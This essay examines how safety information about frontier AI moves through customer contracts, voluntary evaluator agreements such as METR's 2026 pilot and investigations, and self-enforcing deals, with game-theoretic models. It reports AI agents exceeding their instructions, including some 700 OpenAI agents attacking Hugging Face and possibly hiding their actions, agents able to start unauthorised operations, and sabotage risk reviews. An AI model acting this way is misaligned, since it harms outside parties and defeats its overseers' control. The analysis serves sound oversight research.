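A customer that is refused test results might run its own tests. It can measure how accurately a model performs the tasks it needs done, but testing the safeguards is harder because OpenAI forbids customers to bypass its "safety mitigations", and both companies forbid reverse engineering. A bank might need OpenAI's permission to test how easily a fraudster could get around a model's safeguards.

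### Why privacy is the exception

The privacy terms are much more detailed because the law requires much of their content. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles personal data for a customer must have a contract that allows audits, and it must report breaches to the customer without undue delay. OpenAI's addendum offers audits only "to the extent required by Data Protection Laws".

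The law also gives customers a reason to want this information and to bargain for more than the legal minimum. A business normally has 72 hours to report a serious breach to a European privacy regulator, so it needs to hear quickly from any supplier that holds its data. Anthropic's 48-hour limit is more precise than the duty the regulation places on suppliers.

In 2023 some people hoped that the EU's AI Act could get developers to share safety information without regulating them directly. They argued that if the Act required businesses selling finished products to meet safety standards, those businesses would buy only from developers that gave them enough information to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) checked this argument against the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. The institute, which campaigns for stricter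 AI regulation, concluded that developers gave their business customers no enforceable assurance of quality, reliability or accuracy. All five companies sold their services "as is", disclaimed warranties and excluded most kinds of damages. At least four capped their remaining liability at $200 or less, or at the price paid.

This is good evidence that developers were not offering such assurances voluntarily, but it does not refute the argument. The Act was not yet law, so customers did not have the duties that were supposed to make them demand better terms. Privacy law offers the argument some support, with the important difference that it regulates the supplier as well as the customer.

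Some terms have improved since. In 2023 Anthropic required business customers to cover it against almost any claim connected with their use of its models, even if they had followed its rules. It now asks them to cover claims about the data they submit or about breaches of its rules, and it covers them if someone sues over intellectual property. OpenAI gives similar protection. Unlike most vendors in TermScout's sample, both companies also promise not to train models on business customers' content unless the customer agrees. Neither has added a promise to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

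### What customers must tell developers

The contracts also cover safety information that customers give the companies, and these terms are firmer. Anthropic's customers must answer reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use its models. Customers of both companies must promptly report unauthorized access to their accounts.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate certain models as "Covered Models". It may then keep customers' inputs and the models' outputs and review them for safety, even if it has otherwise promised not to retain the customer's data. One sensible reason for such a clause is that a developer that can see many accounts may detect a pattern of misuse that no single customer could. But customers get no right to learn what the reviews find, even when the findings might affect how safely they can use the model.

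The imbalance matters more as customers rely on agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf and require them to supervise the agents in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. To decide how much supervision is enough, a customer would want to know how often and in what circumstances the agents exceed their instructions. OpenAI had learned a good deal about this by November, but its terms do not oblige it to share that information.

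### What buyers with more leverage obtain

Model developers negotiate individual contracts only with their **largest customers**, who usually pay more for better protection, according to an article for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The article, written about two years after ChatGPT's launch, also describes AI addenda, which are extra terms that customers attach to technology contracts. In some addenda, customers ask the vendor to report any issue affecting the "reliability, safety or security" of its system. A vendor may also agree to provide a model card, a document describing a model's intended uses and test results. Together these terms would cover much of what is missing from the standard contracts, but the article does not show how often vendors agree to report safety issues.

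Shelkey (2026), a lawyer who negotiates such deals, reports in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* that sophisticated buyers are pressing for audit rights, performance warranties and liability that depends on results. Vendors are resisting some of these terms but slowly becoming more flexible where AI does critical work. More contracts now include accuracy thresholds and a duty to fix a system that falls below them. Customers can learn from these terms whether a product does its job, which overlaps only partly with whether it is dangerous. A model could meet every accuracy target in a bank's contract and still be very good at writing malicious software.

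Safety information that a large customer obtains is unlikely to reach many others. Both developers' standard confidentiality clauses let the customer share it only with people who need it, such as employees and advisers, unless the law requires disclosure. OpenAI's agreement also bars either side from making public statements about the contract without permission. If a large bank negotiated a right to early warnings, smaller customers might never learn that such a right was available.

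Many businesses have no contract with an AI developer because they buy products that other companies have built on the developer's model. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises such buyers to ask for notice of safety incidents and model updates, and for the right to run red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It also warns that the model supplier's terms may conflict with what the buyer wants. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling tool built on an OpenAI model and asks the toolmaker to report safety incidents. The toolmaker can report what it sees in its own product, but OpenAI's standard agreement does not require OpenAI to tell it about problems elsewhere. The toolmaker must either refuse the clause or promise something it cannot fully deliver.

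**Governments** are large customers too, but they often start from the same documents. US federal agencies can buy through a reseller, Carahsoft, under either a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* or an OpenAI agreement that repeats OpenAI's standard clause on updates. OpenAI's standard agreement gives government customers only the rights other customers have, except where the law forbids this. Agencies can negotiate separate contracts, and national security agencies have the expertise and bargaining power to ask for more. People might use freedom-of-information requests to try to obtain what an agency learns, but US law exempts confidential commercial information, which would probably cover many unpublished test results.

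**Investors** ask for information before they invest, and Taft's *The Expanding Prevalence of AI Clauses in Contracts* reports that they increasingly want promises about AI. The IAPP article describes one widely used form, the National Venture Capital Association's stock purchase agreement. In the October 2024 version, a company seeking investment promises that it has used generative AI tools lawfully, has not entered confidential information into tools that might train on it, and has not put its ownership of important intellectual property at risk by using the tools. In deals involving AI technology, investors also ask how the company trained its models. These promises protect the value of the investment, and none of those described in the article concerns dangerous capabilities.

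An investor in a frontier developer could also ask about dangers, and might get frank answers in confidence. But it would have little reason to pass them on, because news of a serious weakness would reduce the value of its stake.

**Insurers** can question a company about its safeguards before selling it a policy, and may be able to refuse a claim if the answers were false. The answers normally stay between the company and the insurer. *National Law Review* advises customers to require vendors to carry insurance for professional errors and cyberattacks, and to ask for proof. A certificate of insurance shows that an insurer accepted the risk on some terms, but not what the insurer learned. Insurers can also refuse to cover AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes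 AI losses no longer needs to ask about them, so exclusions could reduce how much safety information companies give insurers.

### Sharing between rival developers

Developers have reason to share some information with their rivals, because they face many of the same attackers and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may well work on another's. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could endanger public safety or national security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta had since joined.

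This kind of sharing lets developers fix a flaw before the public hears of it. It also avoids part of Arrow's disclosure problem. Members do not have to price each fact before they see it, because each contributes expecting to receive something useful later.

Only companies that develop frontier models can join the Forum, so customers and possible victims do not take part. If OpenAI had told the other members about its June alert, they might have checked their own hacking tests, but the warning would not have reached Hugging Face. Members may also hesitate to report facts that would embarrass them in front of competitors. Because they share information with one another and not with the public, outsiders cannot easily tell how much each member contributes.

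### Why customers do not get more

Customers may not want the missing clauses, so their absence does not prove that bargaining has failed. A travel agency that uses a model to answer emails gains nothing from knowing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger falls mainly on other people. Customers who do care can read for free what developers publish, and may see no point in paying a lawyer to negotiate a contractual right to it.

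The clauses might also hurt developers more than they help customers. Almost anyone can open a business account, including a rival or a hacker, so warning every customer of an unrepaired flaw would be close to publishing it. Warning a few vetted customers is much less dangerous, which may be why requests for such notices appear in negotiated addenda while standard terms don't promise them.

The other likely reason is weak bargaining power. Most customers have to accept the standard contract or go elsewhere, and OpenAI's agreement cancels any conditions that a customer adds on its own purchase order. But weak bargaining power cannot be the whole explanation, because when businesses worried about copyright lawsuits and losing control of their data, developers responded with better terms, even for customers too small to negotiate. Businesses have not yet demanded safety information as widely.

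The largest customers' negotiated contracts would be the best evidence for choosing between these explanations. If most of them require notice of safety incidents, smaller customers probably lack it because they have weak bargaining power. If hardly any do, cost or lack of interest is a more likely explanation. But those contracts are private, and accounts such as Shelkey's show only that more buyers are asking for stronger terms and that vendors still refuse some of them.

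## What have outside evaluators obtained by agreement?

Outside evaluators have obtained much more safety information by agreement than ordinary customers have. During 2026 several developers let them study unreleased models, read the models' step-by-step reasoning and question staff, although no statute required it. In return, evaluators have accepted limits on what they may examine and reveal. Because evaluators ask specifically for safety information and negotiate for the right to publish some of what they find, their agreements are the closest real test of contracts as a source of this information.

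Most of the public evidence concerns METR, one of the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face breach. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free computing and access to their models. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. Donor funding avoids one obstacle to a market in safety information, which is that no single customer has much reason to pay for a study that its competitors can read for free.

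### The pilot with four developers

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without any human's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Each company also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its research was advancing. Companies also told METR privately about some incidents, according to METR's *Progress Report, March–June 2026*.

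METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR next wrote a public report of more than 300 pages. The companies had no right to approve it, but they received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The pilot gave METR information that customers almost never see, because it covered what the companies were using internally, whether or not they planned to sell it. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, not only when a company launches a product. Such a review could cover a model that OpenAI never meant to release, like the one behind most of the July attack. METR says the depth of its access let it draw a conclusion about the level of risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

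To set up the pilot, METR hired a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to help structure the project and negotiate the agreements. It also thanked staff at the four companies for working through a process that had no established template. This work is a transaction cost that should fall if later agreements copy the first ones. An evaluator with less money or a weaker reputation might not have secured the agreements.

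### Silent exit and other limits

METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability". The most important reason it gave was that, until a company had approved the release of some of its non-public information, the company could withdraw for any reason without METR telling the public. Because approval came after the private reports, a company could read METR's conclusions about it before deciding whether to stay.

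This right weakens unravelling, because people cannot infer bad news from a silence they do not know about. Suppose five companies join an assessment and one leaves after reading a damaging private report. The public sees only four names and does not know that a fifth company took part. If the evaluator had named all five at the start, the departure would have been a warning. There is no evidence that any company left the 2026 pilot, but readers could not have known if one had. METR offered the exit partly to protect its relationships with the companies, and some of the four might have refused to take part without it.

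Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without any note to the reader.

METR also acknowledged holding back. It needs good relations with developers to do its work, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR also dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices are understandable for a study of the whole industry, but a business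 choosing between two developers would want the comparison that METR avoided.

Confidentiality rules also limit what evaluators can say outside their reports. METR tells its staff to base any comment on a developer on public information only. Its guidance treats confirming that METR lacks access to something as a slip, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to. An employee who learned something alarming about an unreleased model would normally have to wait for an official publication, which the developer might have a right to redact. Developers have reason to insist on such rules. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they reached nothing sensitive.

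### What earlier agreements allowed

Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. A company with that right can block an unfavourable report entirely, whereas in the pilot a company could only remove its own non-public facts or withdraw. METR calls the change "a meaningful improvement". An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, said that whether METR could act as an auditor at all would depend partly on companies' willingness to grant access.

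When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about the model and the testing. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The checklist worked partly like a warranty, because METR relied on statements from OpenAI that it could not check. But METR had bought nothing, so it would probably have had no loss to claim for if an answer had been false.

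Later that year Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and asked METR to review it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see the text withheld from the public. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report, again read the unredacted text, and published its views on the redactions.

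An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can still criticize it. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards and gave it more access, so at least one company has tolerated an openly critical evaluator.

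Much of Anthropic's evidence came from internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey, which its report only summarised. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, but its review assessed Anthropic's argument without examining whether Anthropic should have published more of the evidence.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's longest documented stay at a developer ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge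 for model use.

On 15 October, two weeks before the stay ended, Anthropic announced what it called employee-like access for METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it used evaluators because it could not publish everything relevant to safety. It said some of the material would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders see it and publish reasoned conclusions.

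An evaluator who promises confidentiality can partly solve Arrow's disclosure problem. A developer cannot reveal a secret to the public and keep it secret, but it can show it to the evaluator, who then tells the public how much it matters. The public then has to trust the evaluator, and the terms of publication determine how much the evaluator can do to earn that trust.

Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, quotes Anthropic as saying that under the October terms it gave up any veto over METR's publications, which may cover incidents and company practices as well as risks. Anthropic could require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it did not reveal what Anthropic had removed.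 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports that Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

The redaction terms were broader for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. The work had started two months before the October announcement, which may explain the difference.

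Anthropic used this right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might speed up its rivals. That is a serious reason, since an explanation of how one laboratory doubled its pace could help others do the same. But a company would want to keep such material from competitors even if nobody's safety were at stake, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the secrecy served the public. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their content.

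Readers could only partly check METR's conclusion. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Because most of the best evidence was missing, another researcher could not easily narrow that range or argue for a different one.

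### A risk report with two versions

Access to private documents also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written for itself. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a figure above two seemed plausible.

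According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

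This is probably the best example so far of what a voluntary agreement can add to a company's own disclosures. The public statement was not plainly false, so a rule against deception might not have covered it, and nobody could have found the missing uncertainty by reading the public version alone. METR could find it because Anthropic had shared the private version, and could publish it because Anthropic allowed it to disclose those particular facts. But the correction came in November, and until then anyone relying on the August report had the less informative account.

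### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

The agreement on the Hugging Face breach was narrower. On 28 July, METR published a list of what a thorough investigation of such an incident would require, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research did the work. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

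OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as which models had taken part, what instructions they had received and whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Six resembled questions on METR's list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details these terms, and The Decoder summarises the access METR had called for beforehand.

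| What METR said a thorough investigation needs | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

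OpenAI said the model was missing because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, so that its own researchers could not use it either. Under the agreed scope, the investigators also could not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate. A company deciding whether to trust OpenAI's testing in future would probably care more about those questions than about most of the seven.

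The publication terms gave OpenAI considerable control. OpenAI agreed at the outset to let the investigators describe the scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text acknowledged.

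The investigators said they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this affected their judgement while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. The worry is reasonable under a voluntary system. If a harsh report leads the next company to keep its records closed, the public may learn less overall. But the same worry gives evaluators a constant reason to be gentle, especially after a serious incident, when a company has the most to lose and can most easily refuse.

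Even so, the public learned a great deal. Fortune (2026) counted 91 pages in the investigators' report and 37 in the technical report that OpenAI published the same day. The investigators' report established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI also loosened the limits during the work by supplying a larger set of transcripts after the investigators pointed out gaps in the first, though no known contract term required it to.

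### Government testers

Governments have also relied on consent. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to major new models before and after release, for testing and joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models on a voluntary basis, and the British government's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is expressly not legally binding. Such documents record what the parties intend to do, so a government would have little to enforce if a developer stopped sending its models.

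In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published reports on the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The tests were narrower in scope than METR's in 2026 because they covered particular models rather than everything a company was running internally.

Government testers have some advantages over a nonprofit. They can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and officials can act on results that would be dangerous to publish. But unpublished results do little for customers or bystanders unless the government acts on them. Public and private testers also have ties to each other. METR receives funding from the British institute, partners with it, and earns a small part of its income from advising the EU's AI Office.

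### Consent and compulsion

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood unredacted transcripts and the agents' own messages by agreement, whereas California's Attorney General alleges that his subpoenas to the company produced little. OpenAI had good reason to treat them differently, because the researchers had accepted limits on their questions and on what they could publish, while the Attorney General was free to sue and later did. A company that expects to benefit from sharing records may therefore disclose more by agreement than under subpoena, at least at first. The comparison is rough, because the allegations are untested and the public has seen only part of what the researchers saw.

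Voluntary access has also gone further than the disclosure statutes of the time, none of which required the four developers in the pilot to let a private evaluator question their best internal models and read the models' reasoning. Lawmakers would have found such a requirement hard to draft because METR and the companies were still working out what was useful and practical. An agreement can also be changed within days, as OpenAI's second and third invitations were, which is usually impossible with a statute.

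But each of these gains depended on a company remaining willing. METR could not have required a fifth developer to join the pilot, and a developer with something serious to hide has the strongest reason to stay out, so the developers that have opened up most may not be the ones that most need watching. A company whose position worsens can refuse the next assessment or limit it to narrower questions, and the terms may allow it to do so without announcing it. METR has called for the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessment of internal AI use, with clearer standards for what companies must show assessors and the public. Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, but a pledge leaves open what the evaluators may see and publish.

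Access also gives an evaluator no authority over what a developer does next. In May 2026, METR reported that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, and it expected such operations to become harder to stop within months. OpenAI had supplied some of the evidence and allowed METR to use it, but its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

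## Can the parties make such agreements hold by themselves?

Private parties can make an agreement to share safety information hold without a disclosure law if a breach would probably be discovered and would leave the party that committed it worse off. Many AI agreements don't meet the first condition, because the side that promises to share information is often the only one that knows what there is to share. Buyers also have to agree on a price before they have seen the information.

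### Selling a secret without giving it away

Suppose an independent researcher finds a reliable way around a model's safeguards and offers to sell it to the developer. The developer cannot judge whether the method is new or serious until the researcher shows it, and after that the developer can repair the flaw without paying. This is Arrow's disclosure problem, and it also affects a developer selling test results.

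Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *NDAI* through the case of John Harrison, an English clockmaker who built a clock accurate enough to find a ship's longitude at sea. After he showed it to the officials in charge of the longitude prize, they kept changing the conditions, and he waited about forty years for his reward.

The usual remedy is a confidentiality agreement, in which the buyer promises not to use the secret or pass it on without permission. But the seller must detect any misuse, which in principle means monitoring everything the buyer does with the secret, and then gather evidence, sue and prove harm. Stephenson and colleagues cite research on 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many deals never formed, perhaps because founders feared that investors would copy their inventions.

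Safety information is especially hard to police because people can use it without leaving a trace. A developer that repairs a flaw after hearing about it can say that its own staff had already found it. A deployer that reads a bad test result can get the full benefit of the information just by buying another model. Buyers of the information also have reason not to sign, since a developer already working on the same flaw would risk a lawsuit for using what it knew beforehand.

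Stephenson and colleagues propose replacing the buyer's promise with a computer system. The buyer and the seller each send a software agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The seller gives its agent the secret, and the buyer gives its agent a spending limit. The seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over the price. If both accept, the seller gets the money and the buyer gets the secret. If either declines, the system deletes the session and the secret never leaves the environment.

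Suppose the secret is worth *v* if the two sides trade, and the seller could get a fraction *a* of that value without the buyer. In the model, a seller that reveals the secret without protection gets nothing for it. It therefore stays silent and keeps *av*, and the buyer gets nothing. With the hardware, a deal creates an extra *v* − *av*, which the agents split evenly. The seller receives

*av* + (*v* − *av*)/2 = *v*(1 + *a*)/2.

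If *a* is 0.2, the seller's share is 0.6. A secret worth 10 then sells for 6, leaving the buyer 4 better off, while the seller could have made only 2 alone. If *a* is 0.4, the price is 7. An even split gave the same price in the earlier example, where the result was worth 10 to the deployer and cost the developer 4 to reveal.

The result depends on the hardware keeping the secret. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists several attacks, including some that infer secrets from the timing of a chip's memory. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that a thief would need a group of them to collude. Even then, the system is safe only for secrets below a certain value, because a valuable enough secret would tempt the providers to risk getting caught. The seller of a more valuable secret would reveal only part of it.

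The agents must also value the secret fairly accurately, though not perfectly. The buyer's spending limit prevents large overpayments, and the seller's agent can refuse offers that are too low. In an example where the most valuable secret is worth 1 and the seller's share is 0.6, the buyer expects to gain as long as pricing errors stay below 0.4 without a spending limit, or below 0.6 with one. The model assumes that errors are no larger for complicated secrets than for simple ones. This is doubtful for safety information, because experts often disagree about how serious a flaw is.

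A seller can also use cryptography to prove selected facts about a secret without revealing it. Stephenson and colleagues point out that the buyer must then know which facts to ask about. A buyer who wants a forklift might get proof that a product lifts 10,000 pounds and uses very little petrol, but that product could be an elephant. Similarly, a deployer could get proof that a model resists every attack on a list, and later discover that the list left out an important one.

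Secure hardware avoids this by letting the buyer's agent examine everything the seller supplies, but it cannot show that the seller supplied everything. That is a minor problem for the researcher selling a trick, because the buyer's agent may be able to try it out, but a serious one when a developer sells its test record. The developer could leave out the worst results, and the rest would look just as genuine. The buyer would still need a promise that the record was complete and some way to enforce it.

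### What courts can do about a hidden breach

Suppose a developer promises to tell a deployer about every serious weakness it finds in a model. If the deployer hears nothing, it cannot tell whether the developer found nothing or is hiding something. A lawsuit may force the developer to hand over documents, but the deployer has no reason to file one unless it already suspects a breach.

The standard remedy is damages, which aim to put the customer in the position it would have been in if the developer had kept its promise. The customer must prove how large its loss was and that a warning would have let it avoid that loss. In many American states, the time limit for suing usually runs from the breach, even if the customer does not know about it, so a claim over a hidden flaw can expire before the flaw hurts anyone. Even if the customer wins, liability caps in developers' standard contracts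 will often limit how much it can recover.

A court can also order a company to keep its promise, for example by handing over a particular report. But a deployer can't easily ask for a test it has never heard of, and an order that arrives after an accident is too late to prevent it. Courts can forbid a company to publish a secret, but this does little good once the secret is known.

The parties can instead **agree in advance on a sum** the developer owes for each breach, so that the customer does not have to prove its loss. The customer must still prove the breach, and if breaches are hard to detect, the sum has to be large. Suppose the developer gains 30 by hiding a flaw and the customer has a one-in-five chance of finding out. The agreed sum must be at least 150 to make concealment unprofitable, since a one-in-five chance of paying 150 costs the developer 30 on average. But American courts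 generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum far above a reasonable estimate of the loss. If the customer's likely loss was 40, a court might well treat 150 as an unlawful penalty.

### When keeping a promise pays

Companies often keep promises that no court could enforce, because they want to go on doing business together. Economists call such a deal a self-enforcing agreement. Whether it holds depends on what a company could gain by breaking it, what the relationship is worth and how likely the other side is to find out.

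Suppose the relationship earns the developer *V* a year more than it could earn otherwise. Money next year is worth less than money now, so the developer multiplies each year's earnings by a discount factor *d* for every year it has to wait. The future of the relationship is then worth

*dV* + *d*²*V* + *d*³*V* + … = *dV*/(1 − *d*).

If the customer discovers concealment with probability *p* and responds by leaving for good, concealment does not pay as long as

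gain from concealment ≤ *p* × *dV*/(1 − *d*).

With *V* = 10 and *d* = 0.9, the future is worth 90 to the developer. If the chance of discovery is 0.5, a developer that hides a flaw expects to lose 45, so it will not hide one for a gain of 30. If the chance is only 0.2, it expects to lose 18, which is less than the gain, so it will hide the flaw. The developer breaks even when the chance is one in three.

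The relationship may also end for other reasons, such as a rival releasing a better model. The last column of the table shows the case where one in five relationships ends for such reasons each year, which lowers *d* from 0.9 to 0.72.

| Chance of discovery | Expected loss from concealment, stable relationship | Expected loss, one-in-five chance each year of ending anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 5 |
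| 0.5 | 45 | 13 |
| 1 | 90 | 26 |

In the less stable market, a developer would hide a flaw for a gain of 30 even if discovery were certain. Slow discovery also weakens deterrence. If the customer in the stable relationship finds out five years later than expected, the developer's expected loss at a 0.5 chance of discovery falls from 45 to about 27. That is less than the gain of 30, so concealment becomes profitable again.

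The threat to leave also has to be believable and large enough to matter. A business that spends $500 a month cannot put pressure on a frontier developer by threatening to leave. Even a large customer may forgive a breach if it has built its products around one model or suspects that the few alternative developers are no more honest. A breach would hurt the developer more if every customer heard about it, because many could then leave at once. Confidentiality clauses can prevent customers from sharing that news, except where the law voids them.

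An outside evaluator can strengthen these agreements by making a breach more likely to be discovered. Raising the chance of discovery from 0.2 to 0.5 has the same effect as making the relationship two and a half times as valuable. The evaluator can also give a court evidence of a breach that customers usually lack. METR did something similar when it read Anthropic's private risk report and found that the public version had left out an important part of the company's estimate.

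Verification helps less if the developer can control it. METR's 2026 pilot, for example, allowed developers to leave the assessment without the public knowing. Verification would be a stronger check if the developer could not withdraw the evaluator's access, at least for the length of the agreement.

### Could rivals hold each other to a slower pace?

Expectations about the future can also restrain competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier AI development so that safety work could catch up. A common objection is that a company that slows down will lose to a rival that does not. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention.

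In the game, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen only when at least one firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

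The firms can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing with the threshold. Their profits grow faster if both race than if both pace, by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the rate of disaster from racing is below this figure, the firms find the extra profit worth the danger and cannot sustain pacing. When the rate is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is not stable, because a firm with a small lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between these two figures, either racing or pacing can last.

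One of the paper's examples sets α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, which gives the following results.

| Rate of disaster from racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

At a rate of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would each get 0.40 from pacing together and about 0.345 from racing together, measured against their current profits, so both prefer pacing. But if a firm with a small lead paces while its rival races, it gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would get by racing too. Each firm therefore needs to believe that the other will also pace.

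The basic game makes this easier by letting each firm always see the other's capability. The firms can pace until one speeds up, and then both race forever. That threat deters cheating when pacing is worth more to both firms than racing. But real developers can keep their most capable models internal for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it, and assume that the rival sees the model only when it is deployed. A firm that cheats can use the lag to build a lead before its rival responds.

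If the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag is, but if it is high enough, they can sustain it at any lag. In between, they can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag. With the example's values and a constant rate of disaster above the threshold, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag about seven times as long at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress early, and suggest using evaluators like METR, working inside the companies, to do this.

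The firms in the game know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross, whereas real developers disagree about both. The firms also count only their own lost profits, so they may race even when pacing would be better once the harm to everyone else is counted.

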